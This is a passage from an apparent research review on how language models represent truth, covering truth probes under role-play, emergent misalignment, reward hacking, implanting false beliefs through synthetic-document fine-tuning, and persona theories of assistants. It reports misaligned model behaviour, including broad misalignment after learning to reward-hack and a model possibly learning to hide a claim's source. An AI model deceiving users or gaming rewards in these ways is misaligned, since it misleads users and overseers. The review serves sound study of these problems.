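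Llama also showed some of the gap without facts about the character. The gap between believed and matched falsehoods was 0.88 when Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama biographical facts about the character, 0.67 with facts about other historical people, and 0.33 with encyclopedia facts about unrelated subjects. These readings also come from layer 30, so they are weak evidence in either direction. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the character produced a positive gap.

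Open Character Training had a clearer effect. At layer 56, it raised the readings for falsehoods the character believed and lowered them for modern truths that people of the character's era rejected. The model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. This gives the authors account some support, because the signal began to follow the character once training had established the character more firmly.

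### Emergent misalignment as a test

After Llama was trained on bad medical advice, the probe's reading for denials of atrocities rose by 0.29, compared with 0.01 for ordinary factual errors. The rise was 0.48 with the original model's probe, so retraining the probe did not cause it. On a simple version of the world account, this training should not affect the signal for historical facts, because bad medical advice contains no evidence about whether an atrocity happened.

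One explanation is that language models model the people who wrote their text. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice is more likely than most people to hold other vicious opinions, so training on that advice may make the model represent a speaker who holds them. The defense rates support this less well, because the 56% covers 13 kinds of false claims, including ordinary factual errors. The misaligned models defended all kinds at high rates, so they may simply have become more stubborn.

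In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) complicate the idea that emergent misalignment is a change in what a model takes to be true. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false answers that contained nothing harmful. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong.

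They then trained models to assert one false fact at a time, using 12 facts that the original model knew well. They generated the training answers with two kinds of prompt. One instructed the model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The other described a world where the fact was true and what had followed from it. They removed the prompts before training. Training on answers from the second kind of prompt produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

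Models trained on the first version were most misaligned when their truth signal still favored the real fact. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. We would expect the reverse if models became misaligned by accepting the falsehood.

One way to reconcile the two studies is to suppose that a model with a record of the real fact treats a speaker who denies it as a liar, and then behaves like a liar elsewhere. The model would need both a record of the world and a representation of the author. In the mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports experiments, training did shift the models' activations toward dishonesty. But before training, the two versions of the 12 facts looked about equally dishonest on the same measure, so that measure doesn't explain why one version caused more misalignment.

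The result also depends on how we measure what a model takes to be true. After the models were trained on very wrong answers in those four subjects, the truth probe was less accurate at distinguishing those answers from correct ones, but the models still gave the correct answers higher probabilities in multiple-choice questions.

### Conversations that reverse the signal

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model. They asked yes-or-no questions, filled in each possible answer as the model's reply, and applied a probe to the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They summarized the readings with a margin,

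margin = Σ [φ(q, right) − φ(q, wrong)],

where φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q. The margin is positive if the right answers look truer overall and negative if the wrong ones do.

The experiment began with a short conversation in which a user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of each real answer, followed by two questions with wrong answers. Afterward, an ordinary factuality probe gave inverted readings on new science questions, and the model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%. The probe might have been detecting whichever answer the conversation called for, which is normally the true one.

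As a control, the researchers trained a new probe on questions asked with and without the opposite-day conversation, labeling the answers by the facts in both cases. A probe that only detected the expected answer would have failed on the opposite-day examples.

They then used the new probe after two longer conversations. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The readings inverted for questions on the topic of the conversation but held for general facts. Gemma had written neither conversation, and one about consciousness that it did write had a similar effect. The model's own answers followed the same pattern, as this table of the percentage correct shows:

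| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | Not tested | 0 |

The stable readings on general facts support the world account less than they seem to. The authors account also predicts this stability, because a believer in chakras usually agrees with everyone else about whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

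Other results more clearly support the view that truth signals follow what the speaker believes. In a scripted argument, two copies of a model took opposite sides on whether they were conscious, and the readings flipped each time the speaker changed, although the facts stayed the same. But after the model's turn contained a story, framed as fiction, about a civilization inside the sun, the readings on that topic barely changed, as we would expect if the signal followed a storyteller who doesn't believe the story.

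When Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the chatbot criticized its own claims about chakras, the readings moved partway back. They conclude that these reversals reflect the role the model is playing rather than a deeper change in its knowledge or beliefs.

The results on consciousness call for caution because the "factual" answer to whether a chatbot has conscious experiences is disputed. The chakras conversation largely avoids this problem. The readings also come after the answer is in the text, so they can't show that the signal affects the answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers edited activations just before the answer in a way that normally made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same edit made "No" more likely.

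### Why the two studies differ

The studies differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Source of the character | A prompt, biographical facts or fine-tuning | Usually several turns of conversation |
| Who makes the statement | The user | The model |
| Where the probe reads | The last token of the statement | The word "Yes" or "No" |
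| Topics | Outdated beliefs about science and the world | Consciousness and chakras |
| Training data for the probe | Plain true and false statements | Questions with and without opposite day |

Who makes a statement matters for the authors account. A model can play Darwin and still recognize that a user's statement about the aether is false, because Darwin isn't the one making it. Sturgeon and colleagues say their results changed little when they put the statements in the model's turn, but the appendix they cite for this instead describes a check of whether fine-tuning had changed the probe.

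von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested several of these differences using both main models. They had the models answer questions as 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. For each question, they collected the false answer the model gave in character and the true one it gave as an ordinary assistant. They then placed both answers in the model's turn after the same character prompt, so a probe couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart.

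On Llama, existing probes scored between 0.33 and 0.90 on the ranking test used for the quirky-model probes. Guessing gives 0.5 on this test. A new probe scored 0.98 on Llama and 0.90 on Gemma 3. Its training data included simple facts in chat format and questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer.

A standard truth probe scored 0.61 on Llama when read at the last word of the statement and 0.90 when read at the marker that ends the model's turn. Most of the remaining improvement came from adding the questions that required wrong answers.

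Those questions helped because many probes fail to distinguish true answers from answers that follow instructions. In one test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 and required the answer in square brackets. The correct answer was in the wrong format, "(13)", and an incorrect one was in the right format, "[11]". The standard truth probe ranked the correct answer higher in only 7% of comparisons on Llama. A probe like this could appear to track a character's beliefs when it was only detecting that the model had followed its instructions.

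So a character's false answers don't necessarily reverse the signal, even when the model itself gives them. The difference between Llama and Gemma doesn't explain the reversal by itself either, because the new probe worked on both. New Age subject matter also isn't enough to cause a reversal, since the new probe still scored 0.84 on Gemma 3 for a life coach character who taught that thoughts shape reality.

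Probe training doesn't explain the whole difference, since Lampinen and colleagues also included examples with inverted answers in their probe training and still found reversals. But their conversations were longer, and they probed the model at the answer word instead of the end of the turn. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions and left long conversations to future work.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) also found that a probe's training data affects what it detects. They told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person, then showed it true and false statements. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth did little better than chance, but one trained on all the study's settings together worked well. One direction can therefore separate true from false in every setting. But moving the activations along the most general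 direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while moving them along directions specific to one kind of truth increased it. The network may contain a general truth signal without relying on it to answer.

Some topics also seem easier to shift than others. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave eight chat models a one-line instruction to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They had trained truth probes on uncontroversial facts, with the models playing neither character. On disputed claims about subjects such as climate change and election fraud, the probes' readings slanted toward the character's politics. A one-line instruction can therefore shift the signal on contested topics without a long conversation. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the internal direction for a trait such as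 assertiveness also depends on the character a model is playing.

### An experiment that could decide

Nobody has yet tested the same claims with both procedures. A direct test could give Gemma 3 27B a long conversation in which it plays Darwin, as well as the original conversation about chakras. Researchers would place true and false claims about the aether and chakras in both the user's turn and the model's, then apply the probes from all three studies at several tokens.

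If the readings reversed only when Darwin was speaking, the signal would depend on who is speaking. If they reversed in both turns, the conversation would have changed how the model evaluates the claim, whoever makes it. If the aether readings held in both turns while the chakras readings reversed, the topic would be the likely cause. If the result depended mainly on the probe, the original disagreement would be evidence about the probes more than about the model.

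A signal that matched the facts throughout could still represent the assistant's opinions. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, so a probe for the assistant's view would have scored as well as a probe for the facts. All the models in these experiments had also been post-trained, which makes the assistant the usual speaker.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* suggests a way to separate the assistant's view from the facts. It describes training a model on documents that say a claim is false but that Qwen3 believes it. The model acted as if it believed the claim only when its prompt identified it as Qwen3. This behavioral evidence supports the authors account. A truth probe on the same model could show whether the internal signal also follows the belief the documents attribute to Qwen3, or matches their statement that the claim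 is false.

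## What models learn from documents marked false, fictional or unreliable

Another way to test the accounts is to train a model on new documents and see which of their claims it repeats afterward. If a model tracks where text comes from, it should learn less from a document that is labeled false or fictional or comes from an unreliable source. In the painkiller example, the word "effective" was much stronger evidence in an encyclopedia entry than in a novel.

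It is less clear that training rewards this kind of discounting. Suppose every document about a drug begins with a warning that what follows is false, then describes how well the drug works. A model can predict these documents equally well by learning that the drug works or by learning that documents with the warning say it does. The two lessons lead to different predictions only in texts about the drug that lack the warning. If the training data has no such texts, the loss doesn't favor the second lesson.

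### Sources with a track record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave a model evidence about how reliable two sources were, then tested whether it learned more from the more reliable one. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and fine-tuned Pythia, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

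In the first stage, some documents asked and answered questions about a person using the invented name, such as one asking what "xyz" did and answering "queen". Others defined the name, for example by stating that "xyz" means Cleopatra. Each definition included one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. Definitions and questions were in separate documents, so the model could learn which tag to trust only by combining them.

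The second stage introduced new people and contained only definitions, some with each tag. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. When the researchers then asked about the new people, the model answered more questions correctly about those whose definitions had the reliable tag. They describe the differences as small but significant, based on 20 runs with different random strings.

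The gap was relatively larger when the question asked for the person's name. On that question, however, definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen, did better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers are unsure why, but the result suggests that the model may have learned to distrust the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one.

In another version, each tag correctly indicated whether definitions were accurate for only 95% of people in the first stage. The model absorbed wrong definitions with the usually reliable tag better than correct definitions with the usually unreliable one, so it relied more on the source than on the evidence about the particular person.

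A definition's reliability tag may affect how the definition changes the model's weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that reliable definitions produced weight changes more similar to those from the matching questions than unreliable definitions did, but they have no conclusive explanation. The model probably doesn't retrieve a definition's source and use it to determine whether to apply the definition. With the standard word order, a linear probe failed to identify from the activations which tag had introduced the person in a question.

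*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result for two invented news sources that described fictitious chatbots. After fine-tuning, the model gave the more reliable source's answer in every condition. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that in such experiments the model infers each source's reliability from other training data.

A document's style can also serve as a clue to its reliability. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting biographies, written in different styles. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both, then tested which version the model assigned a higher probability to. It favored the newspaper version over the novel version in 63.9% of test statements, and the correctly spelled version over the poorly spelled one in 59.5%. The model still favored the newspaper version when the test statements were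 written in the style of a novel.

The researchers reversed this preference by adding neutral biographies of other people, nine of which agreed with the novel version for every one that agreed with the newspaper version. The model then favored novels for people who had no neutral biographies. So it had learned which kind of document agrees with the rest of the data. Since all the people were invented, a source could be right only in the sense of agreeing with that data.

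These experiments support the authors account, although the effects are modest. A preference of 63.9% means the novel won more than a third of the time.

### How deep an implanted claim goes

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of invented documents that all present a chosen claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, another language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents, averaging about 500 tokens.

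Slocum and colleagues say a model believes a claim if it treats the claim like something it learned in ordinary training. They tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it stood by the claim when challenged. They also applied truth probes to its activations. For comparison, they gave the original model the claim in its prompt, using the most effective of 20 versions written to be as convincing as possible.

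| Test | Claim in the prompt | Claim learned from documents |
|---|---|---|
| Related tasks and estimates | Usually uses the claim | Usually uses the claim |
| Told to ignore its recent training and reason from first principles | Often abandons the claim | Usually keeps it |
| Four-turn debate with another model | Often abandons the claim | Usually keeps it and often argues back |
| Ordinary truth probe | Usually reads the claim as true | Usually reads the claim as true |
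| Probe trained to detect implanted falsehoods | Usually detects it | Usually detects it, but misses the most plausible claims |

The main exceptions were what Slocum and colleagues call egregious claims, which conflict with basic knowledge. A model was trained to treat an inverse cube law of gravity as true. It used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

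The last row of the table comes from a smaller model, in which the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims. They trained the probe on every topic but one and tested it on the topic left out. It detected most of the falsehoods, so some trace of their origin or falsity remained. Some of the features it used were also active on hypothetical scenarios, which might mean the model stores these claims partly as suppositions. But the invented documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have responded to that difference.

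### Warnings that have little effect

Slocum and colleagues then put a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When the researchers simply showed the model these documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false.

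The apparent quality of the source made little difference either. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with respected real ones or fictional ones, or removing them, had no clear effect. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat on some tests, but also made the documents more generic.

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, on documents that repeatedly flagged a claim as false. The model's rate of belief in such claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, so the warnings prevented belief in at most 11.4% of cases. The model rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt. Labeling the claims as fiction didn't solve the problem either.

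Models mostly learned the negation when it was inside the claim. In the painkiller example, this would mean writing that the drug doesn't work, instead of saying that it works and adding that this is false. That makes sense for a system trained to predict each token, because a separate warning leaves the false sentence in the training data, and the model still has to give its words a high probability. Putting the negation inside the claim changes the words the model has to predict. Mayne and colleagues attribute the failure of separate warnings to a bias in training toward solutions that represent the claim as true.

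Even a negation inside a claim may not keep a smaller model from learning the claim as true. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not", the model learned the "is" definitions better, as measured by questions about names. The "is" definitions had no such advantage on questions about attributes, such as the country where a person lived.

### Training a model to pretend

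One kind of framing did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned the model on invented chats in which the assistant asserted false claims. Each chat began with a system prompt that listed the claims, labelled them false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once the system prompt was removed after training, the model no longer showed belief in any kind of claim they tested.

The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents fully prevented belief in egregious claims but not in the rest. A plain warning in the chats, with no instruction to pretend, also helped only with egregious claims. So both the instruction and the chat format seem to matter.

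Slocum and colleagues suggest that training changed a part of the network that handles role-play without changing its ordinary answers. They didn't look inside the network to check this. A simpler explanation is that the prompt left the model with little to learn. Suppose the model would normally give a false answer a probability of 0.01, but gives it 0.90 when told to pretend. With the prompt, the loss on that answer is 0.1 instead of 4.6, so there is much less pressure to change the weights.

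*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) formalizes this idea for a related method called inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for an unwanted behavior during training so that the model is less likely to show it afterward. The prompt's contribution to a response y is

A = log π(y | x, C_s) − log π(y | x, C_0),

where π is the original model's probability, x is the user's request, C_s is the context with the added instruction and C_0 is the context without it. The larger A is, the less of the behavior training has to build into the model itself. In the example, A is 4.5. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that adding a single system prompt to the training data can reduce unwanted side effects of fine-tuning.

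This can't fully explain the result with false claims. The longer warning also summarized the false facts, which should have made the rest of the document easier to predict, yet the model still learned plausible claims from the document. A chat model may respond differently to an instruction in a system prompt because post-training taught it to change its behavior when given one.

Teaching the framing in advance through documents doesn't necessarily have the same effect as putting it in the prompt. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Learning to do this made Llama 3.3 70B misbehave more broadly, but a prompt that described the hacking as acceptable prevented this. The researchers then replaced the prompt with training on about 56,000 documents with the same message, which the model received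 before it learned to hack. The model endorsed the message when asked and defended it in debates. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had seen neither the documents nor the prompt. Asking a model about a claim and challenging its answers therefore don't fully measure how the claim will affect its later learning.

### False facts in the prompt

A claim in the prompt usually influences a model less than one it learned from documents, but training can narrow the gap. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B treat any claim inside a special tag as its own knowledge. They fine-tuned it on invented documents about thousands of false claims. Each training example began with a tagged claim, followed by a document written as if the claim were true.

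The researchers then put new false claims in the tag and measured how often the model's answers acted on a claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. When the original model acted on a tagged claim, its answers almost always cited the prompt.

They also examined the network with the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely. In the original model, words such as "false" and "incorrect" were more prominent when the prompt contained a false claim. In the trained model, a tagged falsehood looked like a true statement by this measure. But the trained model gave up its claims more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about a single claim.

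Further reinforcement learning made the model mention the tag less. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may have taught it to hide the source without changing how much it accepted the claim.

The tag in this study resembles the reliable tag used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. In every training document, the text after the tag agreed with it, so the model had thousands of examples showing that this source could be trusted. It makes sense that the model then trusted the tag on new subjects. The result suggests that a network's internal signs of falsity depend partly on what it has learned about a source, as the authors account would predict.

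The ordinary truth probe in the table usually classified prompted falsehoods as true, even in the original Llama model, which is in some tension with Slocum and colleagues' result. The two results may be compatible, since Slocum and colleagues chose especially persuasive prompts and used a different model and tool. But they show that we can't assume a model always marks a false claim in its prompt as false.

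### How well models read a source in context

Models often misjudge sources in their prompts too. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading which option a predictor had chosen. Both models shifted toward the predictor's choice even when the prompt said the predictor was right 0% of the time, which should have led them to rule that option out.

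In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarize a topic from a reliable source while ignoring an unreliable one. When the unreliable source was Reddit, it influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, depending on the model and the reliable source.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the information from the less credible source could reverse this preference.

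Reading and training therefore differ most clearly when a document carries an explicit warning. A model can recognize that a document in its context is labeled false, and putting a story framed as fiction in Gemma 3's context had little effect on the model's truth signal. But a model fine-tuned on documents with the same kind of framing often learns the claim as true anyway. Models have trouble with subtler differences between sources in both settings.

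### Whether this counts against the authors account

The corpus account best fits the results with warnings, because it predicts that claims spread more when they appear more often, however they are labeled. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, claims typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents helped the less plausible ones take hold. The authors account predicts that a claim will return mainly when the prompt suggests the same kind of document, but claims also returned in ordinary conversation.

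However, the experiments with warnings gave the model little reason to discount the claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included questions whose answers showed which tag marked false information, whereas in the experiments with warnings the model saw no other new text about the subject. On the web, a hoax that a fact-checker describes usually conflicts with many other pages. The documents used by Slocum and colleagues also began with a warning and then continued as if the claim were true, whereas a real article about a false claim would normally explain what is wrong with it. This last objection applies less to Mayne and colleagues, whose documents repeated the warning.

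Andreas proposes that a model sometimes infers what a writer believes while predicting the writer's next words, but doesn't claim that this inference determines what the model stores during training. A network could represent a warning correctly and use it to predict the rest of the document, while the training update still made "effective" more likely after the drug's name everywhere else. The results therefore count against a broad version of the authors account, in which a model stores every claim as the view of the person who made it. They are much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that models represent authors while processing text.

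It is uncertain how far this applies to pretraining, which uses far more varied text and gives a model many chances to learn which sources agree with the others. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that could help test this, in which each document begins with its web domain for the first 90% of training but not for the last 10%. Researchers could add false claims from a consistently unreliable domain and check whether the model still asserts them when no domain is given.

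These results support the world account only slightly. Existing knowledge protected the model better than warnings did, and the probability the original model assigned to a false claim predicted fairly well whether the model would later treat it as true (an r² of about 0.6 on most tests). But plausible falsehoods still replaced correct facts, and ordinary truth probes then classified the false versions as true. The network seems to store what its training text asserts, unless its earlier training makes that assertion very improbable.

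The strongest evidence for discounting also came from base models, while the warnings failed in post-trained models. Post-training could explain part of the difference, but nobody has run both kinds of experiment on the same model before and after it.

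## How training an assistant changes what the model represents

Most of the large models in the role-play and fine-tuning experiments had already been through post-training. To find out what that stage contributes, researchers compare a base model with the chatbot built from it.

Developers usually start by training the model on demonstrations, which are conversations in which the assistant answers well. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but every document is now a conversation of this kind. Developers then train it on people's preferences. *are we aligning the model or just its mask* describes a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference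 optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. Some developers also train on descriptions of the character they want, or on stories about AI systems that behave well.

### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues described the persona selection model in February 2026. On this account, a language model learns to portray many characters during pretraining, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant.

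They describe this as updating a probability distribution over descriptions of the Assistant. Training on a response y to an input x raises the probability of descriptions that made y a likely response and lowers the probability of the others. Because training still leaves a distribution over descriptions, the conversation can narrow it further.

The earlier mix of 70% careful and 30% promotional authors shows how this could make an assistant more truthful. If half of all drugs work, a random author is right 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 81.5% of the time. One demonstration in which the Assistant calls a useless drug useless rules out the promotional authors, so accuracy on every other drug rises to 95%, even though the model has learned nothing about those drugs. A demonstration about a drug that works would have slightly favored the promotional authors, because they say every drug works.

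### Evidence for the persona selection model

Some of the evidence comes from training that affects a model more widely than its content would suggest. Models trained to use archaic names for birds sometimes answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and one said that the United States had 38 states. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Emergent misalignment fits the same pattern.

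Marks and colleagues also point to cases where Claude models said things a human character might say, which nobody would have trained them to do. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

Sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activations into separate features, provide further evidence. Features found in a base model usually also work in its post-trained version. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature is active both when the Assistant faces an ethical dilemma and when a character in a story does. Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make inheritance look more common than it is. One study found features that existed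 only after post-training, but they made up less than 1% of the total.

A commenter on the essay objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. If training on insecure code had not made models malicious, its defenders could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who lack training. One of the essay's writers replied that the flaws in the training data were too blatant to be blamed on a lack of training. The commenter accepted that the bird names were harder to dismiss, but still wanted predictions made in advance.

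*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) draws one such prediction from the theory: researchers should be able to understand much of a chatbot's behavior by examining its base model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) bears on a related prediction, that characters introduced in pretraining should influence the finished assistant. It describes adding material about a desired character from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies a character and post-training selects it, but it also shows that a base model's behavior may reveal little about the assistant it will become.

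### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the Assistant among the other characters a model can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts for each role. The researchers averaged the activations over the responses that fitted the role to get a vector for each character.

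They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The main direction was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between the roles' positions along it. Fantastical characters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near the other. When each direction is scaled so that its two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the nearest end of the main direction, compared with between 0.27 and 0.50 on the next nine.

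The Assistant axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average for the other roles. Moving activations along this axis, away from the Assistant, made models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but after this change it said it was born in São Paulo.

The main directions were nearly identical in the base version of Gemma. However, Lu and colleagues had the base model read responses written by the post-trained model, so part of the similarity could come from the text. In a better test, they added the axis from post-trained models to the activations of base Gemma and Llama models as these completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions then described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore already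 influenced what kind of character the models described before post-training, although the character at its helpful end was human.

Post-training keeps models near that end only loosely. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own nature. The content of the latest user message predicted the model's position fairly well (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77). The researchers could limit the drift by applying

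h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where h is the activations at one layer, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v and brings the position back to 5. Positions above τ stay the same. Doing this at several layers reduced harmful responses to prompts that assigned a harmful character by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and other skills.

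These results are good evidence that the network represents which character is speaking, and they fit the view that models represent authors. They provide less evidence about how the network represents facts. The directions that distinguish characters explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary assistant responses, and Lu and colleagues think much of the rest concerns content and syntax. Applying a truth probe at different points along the axis would show whether the model's representation of the facts changes as it moves away from the Assistant character.

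### Whether anything outside the character has aims

The persona selection model leaves open whether the Assistant explains everything an AI assistant does. Marks and colleagues compare several views, including these:

| View | What has aims besides the characters | Could the model stop portraying characters to pursue those aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing, because the network only runs the simulation | No |
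| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character to portray | No |
| Shoggoth, named after a fictional alien creature | The network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own purposes | Yes |

They illustrate the router with a model that developers train to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might portray Alice, who knows the results but says she doesn't. Or it might portray Alice on most topics and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, no character lies, but the system still misleads the user. A commenter suggested checking whether a probe trained on the first kind of deception would detect the second.

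Post-trained models often behave like base models when their input isn't formatted as a chat. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued one such input, a request for a poem about cats, as part of a programming notebook. This counts against the idea that the network pursues its own aims in every context.

But there are exceptions. In one experiment, a user's message said that a coin flip would decide between a probability problem and a task about poisoning a city's water. When predicting the rest of the message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned 88% to the result that led to the probability problem and 1% to the other. The preference held across many versions of the test, while the base model usually gave each side about 50%. Because the user was reporting the flip, a change confined to the Assistant's character wouldn't explain this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model may have come to give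 the Assistant's traits to other writers, that the network itself may have acquired the preference, or that it may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory as roughly true but incomplete. When a model reasons, it can write an answer, then "wait", then a different answer, and finally choose the best. The mechanisms for this need not belong to any character, although a character can affect which answers the model considers and chooses. The essay also argues that a model trained far beyond human ability would have no example in its pretraining text to copy. A reader replied that the traits developers had already reinforced would probably persist. Marks and colleagues themselves expect that much more post-training could make the theory less complete.

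### What carries over from the base model

Another view is that post-training turns a predictor of authors into a system that answers questions about the world. If so, we might expect large changes in how the network represents facts. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*.

Researchers gave base and post-trained models pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the true statement into the false one, one position at a time, and recorded how far the answer moved from FALSE to TRUE. For Llama, the resulting maps of where the network keeps this information correlated at 0.98 or higher between the base and fully post-trained models. The researchers set the lower half of the values to zero before comparing the maps,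 which would hide small differences. Copying activations from the base model into the post-trained one nearly always worked, but copying them in the other direction often failed. Post-training therefore seems to have kept the old representations and added some that the base model can't use.

The truth direction also carried over, but the direction that controls refusals did not. This table gives some of the results for the fully post-trained Llama model:

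| Test on the post-trained model | Using its own direction | Using the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a truth probe on statements about cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Accuracy of a truth probe on miscellaneous facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |
| Refusals of harmful requests after removing the refusal direction (98% before) | 1% | 95% |

Adding the base model's truth direction also changed the post-trained model's TRUE and FALSE answers about as effectively as adding the post-trained model's own direction. On statements about cities, the base model's direction worked better on the post-trained model than on the base model itself, where a probe was only 81% accurate. Post-training may have made an existing distinction clearer, but this improvement didn't occur on every subject.

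Du and colleagues read the activations just before the model wrote TRUE or FALSE, so the direction they found might represent the coming answer. They also used uncontroversial statements, which can't show whether the model represents the facts or the consensus. The results still make it unlikely that post-training builds a representation of the facts from scratch.

Representations of characters also survive post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits that form early in pretraining still change the behavior of the finished assistant. Post-training suppresses some of these traits, mainly during DPO. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes for emotion worked equally well on base and post-trained models. If the world account is right, the record of facts should largely survive, and if the authors account is right, the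 other characters should remain available. Both predictions seem to hold, so the survival of a representation doesn't favor either account.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are correct. In 2022 and 2023, studies by Kadavath and colleagues and by OpenAI found that base models were well calibrated and that post-training made them less so. Later work on newer models confirms this and helps explain it.

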